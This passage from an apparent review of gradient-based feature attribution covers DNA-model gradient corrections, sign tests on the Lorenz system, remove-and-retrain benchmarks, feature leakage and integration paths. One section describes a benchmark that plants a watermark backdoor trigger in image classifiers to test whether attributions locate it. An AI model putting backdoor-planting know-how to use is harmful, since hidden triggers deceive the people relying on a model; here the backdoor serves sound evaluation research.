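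Majdandzic and colleagues tested it using 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 bases each, containing motifs, short patterns that particular proteins recognise. Sequences in the positive class held three to five "core" motifs, drawn from patterns for five proteins. The negative class drew from a pool that also included 100 other motifs. The researchers trained four kinds of convolutional network 50 times each from different random starting weights, and compared the attributions with the known positions of the motifs.

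The angle between a gradient and the simplex shows how much of the gradient the correction removes. At 30 degrees, the off-simplex part is half as long as the whole gradient, and at 60 degrees it is 87% as long. In a typical map, 20% to 40% of positions had angles above 30 degrees, 10% to 20% above 45 degrees, and 5% to 15% above 60 degrees. The angle in the worked example is extreme, at about 82 degrees. Larger random starting weights led to larger off-simplex gradients, which is expected if training leaves that part of the gradient partly at its initial value.

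The correction improved raw gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (a version of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines) on all three measures that Majdandzic and colleagues used. However, one of these measures, cosine similarity, favours the correction by design. They subtracted 0.25 from each probability in the true motif, so the four target values at a position add up to zero. Subtracting the mean from the four gradients therefore leaves their dot product with the target unchanged and can only shorten the gradient, so it can only raise a cosine similarity that starts out positive. If the motif always has a G at the position in the example, the target is (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25). The dot product is 1 both before and after the correction, but the cosine similarity rises from 0.11 to 0.82.

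The other two measures also improved, which is more informative because their definitions don't guarantee an improvement. They use only the score of the base present at each position, and quantify how well these scores separate motif positions from background positions.

The gain was modest in many cases. *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, calls it "small, but significant", whereas the 2023 paper calls it substantial. According to the workshop paper, if the gradient at a position makes an angle θ with the simplex, the correction can raise cosine similarity there by at most 1 − cos θ, which is 0.13 at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 60. Most gradients were already close to the simplex, so most corrections were small. Angles tended to be wider at background positions, where the correction reduced false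 signals.

Nobody knows the correct attribution for real data on where proteins bind to DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map from 50 networks instead. Corrected maps were closer to this average, especially at positions with large angles. This shows that the correction makes networks agree more, which is weaker evidence than a match with planted motifs. They warn that the correction removes only noise from the off-simplex direction and leaves other noise in place. But they rarely saw it make a map look worse, and they recommend always applying it, which takes one line of code.

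Real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex, although Majdandzic and colleagues describe the part of the gradient within it as supported by data. A point halfway between C and G, for example, is on the simplex but is not a DNA sequence. Suppose the network's output between C and G is t − sin(2πt), where t runs from 0 at C to 1 at G. Replacing C with G raises the output by 1, but the slope at C is 1 − 2π, or about −5.3. The corrected gradient can therefore have the wrong sign for a real mutation if the network's output curves enough between the corners.

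Experiments can test whether trained networks do so. Researchers can measure the effect of every possible mutation by making each substitution and running the network again, a procedure called in silico mutagenesis. For 200 bases this takes 600 extra runs, while a gradient estimates all the effects in one backward pass. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, found that gradient estimates resembled the measured effects about as closely as the measured effects of different models resembled each other. So the slope at one corner is usually a reasonable guide to how the output changes at the next, although the study compared whole profiles and does not give the share of mutations whose estimated effect has the right sign.

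Genomics researchers have not settled on one way to treat the four gradients. In 2026, *Machine learning reveals sequence and genomic context features underlying Alu-specific effects* added up their absolute values at each position. For the gradients (5, 4, 6, 5), this gives 20, whereas subtracting the mean first gives 2. A position could therefore look ten times as important because of a direction in which DNA cannot vary. *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks*, also from 2026, used gradient times input from a standard software library.

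Others work with the network's outputs instead. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) subtracts the mean over the four bases from predictions for real substitutions. These have no off-simplex error to remove, so the subtraction only expresses each base relative to the average base. According to *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (2026), such experiments are preferable to gradients because signed effects cancel when a model's many outputs are pooled into one number, and taking absolute values loses their direction. Koo also helped develop an alternative that explains a network through a simpler model that imitates it, described by Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*. None of this work contradicts the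 simplex correction, but the correction hasn't become a universal step.

### Signs in a chaotic system

In weather and climate research, known equations can supply the correct attributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes an early example, a synthetic benchmark that Mamalakis and colleagues published in 2022. The output was a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so every input's true contribution was known. The benchmark showed that sensitivity and attribution are different quantities, but it included no interactions between features.

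The Lorenz-63 system does have interactions. It is a simplified model of a fluid heated from below, with three variables that follow the equations

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system circles within one of two lobes, arranged like a butterfly's wings, and crosses between them at irregular times. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Because the system's equations are known, the researchers could also compute the exact derivative of the true forecast without the network.

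They built a separate reference for each of three families of methods, by putting the exact derivative into each family's formula in place of the network's gradient:

| Methods | Meaning of a positive score for y | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | A slight increase in y would raise the forecast | The exact derivative |
| Gradient times input, LRP | Judging by the slope at the current state, the value of y makes the forecast higher than it would be if y were zero | The derivative multiplied by the state |
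| Integrated gradients, SHAP | The difference between y and its average value makes the forecast higher than the forecast for the average state | The derivative averaged along a path from the average state, multiplied by the distance |

We can check these meanings by hand over a very short time. After 0.01 time units, the new value of x is approximately 0.9x + 0.1y. The derivative with respect to y is +0.1, because a higher y would raise x. But if y is −8, its contribution compared with y = 0 is −0.8, because that value lowers x. A forecaster would use the positive sign to predict the effect of a small error in y and the negative sign to explain why the forecast for x is low.

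The results at 500 states of the system followed this division. Signed scores from the raw gradient were almost uncorrelated with those from gradient times input and LRP (−0.08 to 0.02). Taking absolute values raised the correlations to as much as 0.35. The families therefore differ more in the direction they assign than in the importance, and a map of absolute values would hide much of the difference.

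The signs from the attribution methods matched those of the corresponding reference in 90% to 100% of cases, and those of a reference for a different family in 65% to 76%. These figures leave out the smallest quarter of the reference values, whose signs are mostly numerical noise. According to the paper, agreement with the wrong reference is fairly high because all the references use the same derivatives. The signs can still differ because multiplying a derivative by a negative number reverses its sign.

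Methods within a family could also disagree. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with two versions of LRP, but only 0.68 with a version that used a positive-only rule in one layer. Higgs and colleagues advise against such rules when the output is a signed physical quantity, because weather often depends on a balance between opposing effects. The rules may still be suitable for finding what drives an extreme event.

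More surprisingly, the explanations were least accurate where the forecasts were best. Forecast errors are larger between the two lobes, where a tiny disturbance can decide which way the system goes. Yet for six of the seven methods, the scores were closer to their reference where disturbances grow much faster in some directions than in others. Inside the lobes, errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong derivatives. The states of the Lorenz system also lie on a set that is almost flat, so the data only weakly constrain the derivative across it. This may also have made the explanations less accurate, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

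Software computes a network's derivative exactly, so any mismatch between the raw gradient and the equations' true derivative is an error in what the network learned, not in the attribution method. In full-scale weather models, researchers can check for such errors by comparing a network's gradients with those of a physics-based model. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found a close match for Cyclone Xynthia, with both models' gradients linking its strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of GraphCast, a neural weather model, were numerically exact but overestimated sensitivity to moisture by a factor of ten. These comparisons are less conclusive than the Lorenz test because a physics-based model is itself an approximation.

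### Sign changes near a boundary

Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks*, studied a setting where the correct function is simple enough to draw. A linear program is the problem of finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as the most profitable production plan within a budget. They trained networks on 100,000 random points from one such problem, some of which satisfied the constraints and some didn't. Each network learned a different description of the problem.

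One description was the distance to the nearest constraint boundary, counted as positive on both sides. With a single constraint x ≤ 4, this is the absolute value of 4 − x. The gradient is −1 just below 4 and +1 just above it. At x = 3.9 the output is 0.1, and a very small increase in x lowers it, as the negative gradient indicates. But increasing x to 4.2 crosses the boundary and raises the output to 0.2.

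Another description kept the sign of the distance, so the function was 4 − x, with a gradient of −1 everywhere. The boundary was in the same place in both cases, so the reversal came from the quantity the network had to predict. Anyone reading the signs near a boundary needs to know which quantity that is.

The networks also changed the gradient at the boundary. They replaced the absolute value's sharp corner there with a smooth curve, so the gradient passed through zero in a narrow band. When the output was 1 for allowed points and 0 for forbidden ones, the networks turned the step into a very steep slope. The gradients were then extreme next to the boundary and almost zero elsewhere, though their relative sizes could still show which features mattered.

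Busch and colleagues use the term *directedness* for methods whose sign describes the effect of increasing a feature. The raw gradient and LIME both have this property, and LIME's maps looked more and more like gradient maps as the sampled points got closer to the input. Their version of feature permutation does not have it. It swaps a feature's value for one from a nearby point and subtracts the new output from the original. At x = 4 in the absolute-value example, moving 0.1 either way raises the output from 0 to 0.1, so the score is −0.1. The negative sign means the output is lower at this point than at its neighbours, not that increasing x lowers the output. On a steady slope, changes in the two directions cancel and the average score is close to zero, even if the feature has a strong effect.

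Busch and colleagues compared the methods mainly by looking at maps of a problem with two features, plus two examples with five features. They explain why signs differ near boundaries, but they don't measure how often this misleads users of larger networks.

### Locating a planted trigger

The sign hinders attribution in some tasks. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in image classifiers by adding a faint watermark, the trigger, to some training images and relabelling them as a chosen class. The trained network then assigned almost any image with the trigger to that class.

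An attribution method should now be able to identify the trigger. Yang and colleagues ranked the pixels by attribution and replaced the highest-ranked ones, as many as the trigger covered, with the same pixels from the clean image. They recorded how much of the trigger these pixels covered and how often the network still predicted the planted class. Restoring the original pixels disturbs an image less than painting pixels black, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a partly restored image may still differ slightly from the training data.

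They ran the test on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Taking absolute values improved the results on all three datasets for the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of Grad-CAM that uses input gradients to add detail. Methods that integrate gradients along a path benefited less consistently, and depended less on absolute values when the images were darker. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because dark images are closer to the black baseline. Taking absolute values made little difference for ordinary Grad-CAM.

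Absolute values help because a trigger can make pixels darker as well as brighter. Suppose it darkens a pixel from 0.8 to 0.2, and the gradient for the planted class at that pixel is −3. Brightening the pixel would weaken the trigger, so the negative sign is correct. But ranking pixels from most positive to most negative puts this one near the bottom, instead of near the top where its absolute value would place it.

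A suitable baseline would also solve the problem. With the clean image as the baseline, the pixel's contribution is approximately (0.2 − 0.8) × (−3) = +1.8, so it scores positive without discarding any signs. The people who planted the trigger could calculate this because they have the clean image, but someone searching for an unknown backdoor doesn't have it and can use the absolute value as a practical substitute. The benchmark therefore supports using absolute values to find where a network is sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the discarded signs were correct.

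The benchmark also compared gradients of logits with gradients of probabilities, and logits located the trigger better for both gradient and path-integration methods. The same function added to every logit could in theory make their gradients meaningless, but this evidently did not happen in these networks.

### When the network does not use the planted cause

The planted patterns are known, but the network may have learned to predict the labels in another way. In the synthetic DNA test, a positive sequence could contain five core motifs, and a network might make a confident prediction from three of them. An attribution that scored the other two near zero would then describe the network correctly but receive a lower score. The scoring can also err in the opposite direction. Majdandzic and Koo noticed that exact copies of a motif sometimes arose by chance in the background. The scoring treated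 these copies as irrelevant, although the network could not distinguish them from planted ones.

Careful design can reduce the problem. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) used DNA sequences in which the positive class contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and the negative class contained only one of them, once or twice. Neither pattern alone identifies the positive class, so a network that classifies well must use both. Most of this network's mistakes came from patterns that had appeared by chance. In the comparison shown, gradient times input missed GATA, and the attribution is more likely to be at fault than the network. Subtracting the mean of the four gradients would not help if all four were close to zero, as happens under saturation.

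With a backdoor, we can be similarly sure that the trigger as a whole matters, because adding it changes the network's prediction. We can be less sure which of its pixels matter. A network might recognise a watermark from one corner, and a method that marked only that corner would then be right, even though it found only a small part of the trigger.

Natural mutations are harder to interpret. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) treated the location of a known mutation as the correct attribution and checked whether the highest attribution fell within the mutated codon, a unit of three bases. The methods tested included integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation. For mutations that neither affected the Kozak sequence, which marks where a cell starts to build a protein, nor created a new stop signal further along, the highest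 attributions were on average far from the mutation. Either the methods failed to identify what the network was using, or the network made little use of those mutations. Running the network on each sequence with and without the mutation would help distinguish these explanations, because a barely changed output would suggest that the network made little use of the mutation.

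## Experiments that remove features

Nobody knows the correct attribution for ordinary photographs and text, but researchers can check whether an attribution predicts what happens when features are missing. In removal tests, such as the pixel-deletion tests described earlier, the output should fall further when they remove the highest-ranked features than when they remove random ones.

Removing a feature means replacing it with a value that should carry no information, such as the average colour for a pixel or a mask token for a word. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes two common measures, where p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

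comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the top k features)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(top k features only)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the top features alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

These measures use only the order of the features, so signs matter only when they change the order. Suppose a model rates a film review by adding 3 for "superb", −2 for "slow" and 0.1 for "film", for a total of 1.1. Signed scores rank the words "superb", "film", "slow", and removing the first two leaves −2. Absolute values rank them "superb", "slow", "film", and removing the first two leaves 0.1. The signed order lowers the rating more because it removes both words that raised the rating and keeps the one that lowered it.

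### Remove and retrain

Removing pixels can also lower the output because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

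Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network for each set of damaged images:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times to allow for chance.
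4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is better for the attribution, because it suggests that the removed pixels carried more information.

Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, on photographs of food and on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. Raw gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad generally did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Squared SmoothGrad did far better than random, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the image.

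They also ran the opposite test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. Comparing the two tests helps explain the poor results. In both columns below, a new network receives only a tenth of the pixels. Accuracy on intact Birdsnap images was 66.65%.

| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top 10% of pixels | Accuracy with only the bottom 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 38.1% |
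| Raw gradient | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 55.0% | 9.2% |

With SmoothGrad, the pixels at either end of the ranking were enough for nearly full accuracy. This is probably because, as in the deletion tests, a signed ranking splits the informative pixels between its two ends, whereas squaring moves them all to the top. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient map without averaging, it went from worse than random to slightly better than random. They concluded that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one.

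ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels carry about the label. A pixel that counts against a class can carry as much information as one that counts for it, so a signed map can score poorly on ROAR even if its signs are correct.

### A different network

Retraining makes the damaged images familiar, but the test then measures a different network from the one that the attribution explained. An artificial dataset used by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features, which all contain varying amounts of the same random noise, but only four contain a signal about the label. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but the accuracy of retrained models stayed the same until only the informative features were left.

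The formula for the data implies that the original model usually gives weight to the 12 features that carry no information about the label, because they help it estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Removing them therefore harms that model, although Hooker and colleagues present the early fall in its accuracy as misleading. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with each other. Retraining therefore correctly measures which features are informative, but it can miss features that the original model used.

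Redundancy causes a similar problem. If two features carry the same information, removing one has no effect after retraining, even if the original network relied only on that one. Hooker and colleagues removed increasing shares of the pixels partly to detect a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy was gone.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) add in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining takes a lot of computation and can leak the correct label. The original network helps to choose which features to remove, so the new network may be able to predict the label from which features are missing.

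### Models that expect missing words

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* instead proposed training the original model on masked inputs, so that the inputs used to judge an explanation resemble the training data.

Madsen and colleagues developed this approach for RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. During the final stage of training, they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text in the other half. This did not reduce accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets. A statistical test of the model's internal activations usually found nothing unusual about masked inputs, whereas it often did after ordinary training. The test can detect abnormal inputs but, as Madsen and colleagues point out, it can't prove that inputs are normal.

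They then masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps, recomputing the attribution each time, and compared the fall in accuracy with that from random masking. The scores below are the area between the two accuracy curves, in percent. Higher is better, and a negative score means the ranking did worse than random masking.

| Method | Film reviews, signed | Film reviews, absolute | Story questions, signed | Story questions, absolute |
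|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |

Keeping the signs greatly improved integrated gradients and one-at-a-time masking. Accuracy can fall below chance when only words that oppose the correct answer remain, as in the "superb" example. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives signed methods an advantage that absolute ones cannot match. One-at-a-time masking also benefits from using the same operation as the test.

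Gradient times input did better when features were ranked by its absolute value, and on film reviews its signed ranking was worse than a random one. One possible reason is that each token is encoded as a long list with a 1 for the word present and a 0 for every other word, like the bases in the DNA models. Part of the gradient may therefore reflect the effect of raising all the entries together, which cannot happen in real text.

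### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli adapted remove-and-retrain in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* to test whether pixels with larger gradients matter more. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, trained one network on only the top k% of pixels and another on only the bottom k%, and subtracted the accuracies:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

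A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

The results for ordinary training varied. A simple network trained on photographs of house numbers scored above zero at every k below 100%. On FashionMNIST, a similar network did no better than random for most values of k. ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero when k was less than about 40%.

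Adversarially trained networks, whose gradients lie closer to the data manifold, scored above zero on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised the scores. Adversarially trained versions of three other network designs also outscored the ordinary versions on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the pixels kept, the ordinary versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and the adversarially trained versions all scored about 15.

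An appendix repeats the test with pixels ranked by gradient times the sign of the input, the formula also known as GxSI. On CIFAR-10, this signed ranking did better than absolute values for an ordinary network when k was below 50%. That could simply mean a score closer to zero, because a signed ranking tends to put informative pixels at both ends, as the Birdsnap figures suggest. On FashionMNIST, the signed ranking was no better than random for an ordinary network. For an adversarially trained one, it was better than random at every k below 100%. (The introduction to the appendix says that signed gradients fail for robust networks too, which does not match this detailed description.)

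DiffROAR still tests retrained networks, and Shah and colleagues say their method's main limitation is the assumption that these networks learn the same features as the original. Without retraining, the advantage of robust networks was less consistent. The ResNets gave similar results with and without retraining, but without it the simpler networks scored above zero after either standard or robust training.

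### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in either its top or bottom half, chosen at random, and this digit determines the class. The other half contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes.

Both ordinary and robust networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blanked out the pattern. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

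When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the original problem *feature leakage*, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

Leakage can provably occur in a simplified version of the task, where one of several positions holds the signal. A very wide network that separates the classes by the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might appear, and zero gradients where it never does. In an experiment with five possible positions, an ordinary network behaved this way, while a robust network's gradients highlighted only the position that held the signal.

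A model that adds up five inputs, one of them +1 or −1 and the rest 0, shows the same effect. The gradient is 1 for all five, and the positive sign is locally correct, because a small increase in any input would raise the output. But only one input contributed to the actual output. Gradient times input would give the four inputs that are 0 a score of zero. This helps less on BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant half of the image contains a pattern instead of blank space. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and a method that covers small patches of the image all highlighted the pattern too.

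Shah and colleagues also checked whether the misleading gradients were left over from the network's random starting weights. On four standard image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. Leftover randomness therefore does not seem to explain most of the gradient in these networks, though it may explain small gradients in directions that the data never use, as in the earlier linear example.

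### Removing inputs that count against the answer

In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) found that removing features can make a classifier more accurate. They used the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so a negative gradient means raising the input would help the network give the right answer. They ranked negative gradients highest and positive ones lowest.

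On handwritten digits in ten classes, the original accuracy was 99.03%. The table shows the accuracy after they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the dataset's average value, without retraining:

| Share removed | Random | Absolute gradient | Signed gradient | Signed gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 77.2% | 89.2% | 98.4% |

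Removing the lowest-ranked pixels raised accuracy above its original level only with the signed rankings. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels, the signed rankings lowered accuracy more at first but less later. With 10% of the pixels gone, accuracy was 58.5% for the signed gradient and 69.3% for the absolute gradient. With 50% gone, it was 41.6% and 25.2%. In a simpler task with only the digits 0 and 1, the signed rankings lowered accuracy more at every level of removal. Removing the top 90% cut accuracy to 34.8% with the signed gradient and 20.4% with gradient times input, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing. With absolute values, accuracy fell only to 53.7%. A detector of singing in audio recordings also improved when the researchers removed some of its lowest-ranked inputs.

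Subramanian and colleagues found the importance of the sign counterintuitive, because a sign indicates direction and not importance. But the first-order approximation predicts it. Replacing an input xᵢ with a value r changes the loss by about

(r − xᵢ) × gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss. Take a white pixel with value 1 and a gradient of +2, and replace it with an average value of 0.1. The loss should change by about −0.9 × 2 = −1.8, which is an improvement. The pixel was counting against the correct answer, so removing it helps. An absolute ranking would treat it as one of the most important pixels and keep it.

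The formula also explains why the results reversed when Subramanian and colleagues replaced pixels with the brightest value. In that case r is at least as large as xᵢ, so a positive gradient predicts a higher loss. When r is close to zero, the formula is approximately −xᵢgᵢ, so gradient times input estimates the effect of the removal. This may be why it did better than the raw gradient, a result they did not explain.

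The gains in accuracy can't be used to improve a classifier, because choosing the pixels requires the correct label. When the researchers used the label to choose two of the 784 pixels and filled the others with the average value, the 0-or-1 classifier was right 99.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 78.7% when they filled the others with the darkest value instead.

### Newer doubts about removal tests

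The shape of the removed area can affect a ROAR score as much as the quality of the attribution does. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern contains any information about the network, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation.

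Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a variant of ROAR designed to prevent the shape of the removed regions from revealing the class.

This makes the success of squared gradients less convincing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of the improvement from squaring may come from the shape of the removed regions. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering brought ordinary SmoothGrad up to the level of its squared version, which lends some support to this explanation, although their test did not involve retraining.

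The choice of output can also change the sign of a feature's score. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature can support a class weakly and still receive a negative score. Suppose a feature raises the "cat" logit from 2 to 2.5 and the "dog" logit from 1 to 2. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.73 to 0.62 because the "dog" logit rises more. A signed ranking based on probabilities would put this feature near the bottom, although it contains information about both classes.

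The results of tests without retraining depend on the value that replaces the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with that value. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) also reports that, for breast MRI scans, the order of the two best methods depended on how the researchers removed parts of the image. They blocked the model's attention to those parts, which requires no replacement pixels.

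Other recent tests use a different measure or a different way of removing content. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) counts how often a language model's prediction changes, and ignores falls in probability that leave the prediction the same. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the content being tested, and compares the result with the result of removing the same amount of content at random.

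The benefit of discarding signs depends on the test. It is clearest when the test uses a retrained network, which can draw on any information about the label. When the test uses the original model, accurate signs help to separate features that support an answer from features that oppose it, as they did for integrated gradients in RoBERTa and for loss gradients on digits. The sign also has to match the type of removal, since the same loss gradients gave the opposite result when bright pixels replaced dark ones.

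The advantage of adversarially trained networks has broader support, because it appears in both DiffROAR and BlockMNIST, where no retraining is needed. But most of that evidence concerns the size of the gradient, not its sign. Removal tests also score whole rankings, so a method can do well even if it gets the signs of many less important features wrong. Measuring sign accuracy requires changing features one at a time and comparing the predicted direction of each effect with the observed direction.

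## Experiments on baselines and integration paths

For an input x, a baseline b and a model with derivatives gᵢ, integrated gradients gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

The integral is the average derivative for feature i as t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). Software approximates it by computing the gradient at perhaps 50 or 100 points along the line. The method is complete, meaning the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).

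Averaging the gradient along a line solves the saturation problem in the earlier example, f(x) = min(x, 1). The gradient is 0 at x = 2, but on the line from a baseline of 0 to that point, it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

### How a path divides the credit

The line can be replaced by any smooth or jointed path γ(t) that starts at the baseline and ends at the input. The score becomes

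φᵢ = ∫₀¹ gᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. These scores are also complete, but they depend on the route. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other one. On the straight line both features equal t, so each gets the integral of t, which is 1/2. If x₁ changes first, x₂ is still 0 while it moves, so x₁ gets nothing. Then x₂ rises with x₁ at 1, and gets all the credit.

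| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ rises to 1, then x₂ rises to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ falls to −1, x₁ rises to 1, then x₂ rises to 1 | −1 | 2 |

The scores in every row add up to 1. Changing the path between fixed endpoints can only move credit from one feature to another, whereas changing the baseline can change the total. A path can still reverse a score's sign, as in the last row, where x₁ has a negative score although setting it to zero at the input would lower the output.

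Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that this freedom comes entirely from interactions between features. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every path gives the same scores. They also distinguish paths on which each feature moves only towards its final value from paths on which features can also move away from it. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input always scores zero on the first kind of path, but can get a nonzero score on the second.

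### The case against straight lines

A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened copies of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Anders and colleagues showed that the training data do not determine a model's gradients at such points, yet integrated gradients uses those gradients to compute its scores.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) reviews work showing that, in ordinary networks too, the straight-line path can collect large gradients at irrelevant pixels, and that stretches where the output has levelled off can contribute too much to the attributions. One remedy, Guided Integrated Gradients (Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), tries to avoid regions with large gradients by moving the features with the smallest derivatives first at each step. But Zaher and colleagues warn that such a path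 may stray far enough from the straight line to reach regions associated with adversarial examples.

Their own method tries to keep the path close to realistic images. They train a variational autoencoder, which turns images into short codes and back, then look for the shortest route between the codes of the baseline and the input. A route's length is the total change in the decoded image along it. They decode the route into a sequence of images and integrate the classifier's gradients along that sequence.

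Zaher and colleagues report clearer maps and much better resistance to attacks that change an image slightly so that its map resembles another image's. But they trained their classifiers on images that the autoencoder had rebuilt. The paths and the training data therefore came from the same learned surface, which favours the method. A classifier trained on the original photographs might behave differently along these paths.

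#### Transport paths

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to set both the baseline and the path. They start from optimal transport, which seeks the way to turn one distribution into another, here random noise into photographs, with the least movement, measured by squared distance. A flow model learns to approximate this transport. To explain a photograph, they run the flow backwards to find a matching noise image, then run it forwards and integrate the classifier's gradients along the path.

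The main advantage is that the classifier does not influence the path, so the explanation does not depend on a path chosen to suit the gradients being explained. Zhang and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions on the path and the models, that once a path is fixed, the integral above is the only way to divide the credit that meets a list of requirements including completeness and linearity.

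Zhang and colleagues found that retraining the flow to make its paths straighter gave more consistent maps. The rank correlation between maps from flows with different random seeds rose from 0.66 to 0.88. On a deletion test with CIFAR-10 photographs, where lower is better, transport paths scored 0.456 and integrated gradients 0.670. On photographs of faces, the scores were almost equal, at 0.184 and 0.188. They do not claim that their paths stay on the data manifold. The paths start from noise, so the early images cannot look like photographs.

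#### Fisher-Rao paths

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the baseline by the classifier's prediction instead of the image's appearance. The reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Starting from the input, the method changes the image step by step so that the prediction moves towards this reference.

The intermediate predictions follow the shortest path under the Fisher-Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns a prediction into a point on a sphere, where the shortest path is an arc of a great circle. With two classes, the halfway point between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.82, 0.18), while the simple average is (0.745, 0.255).

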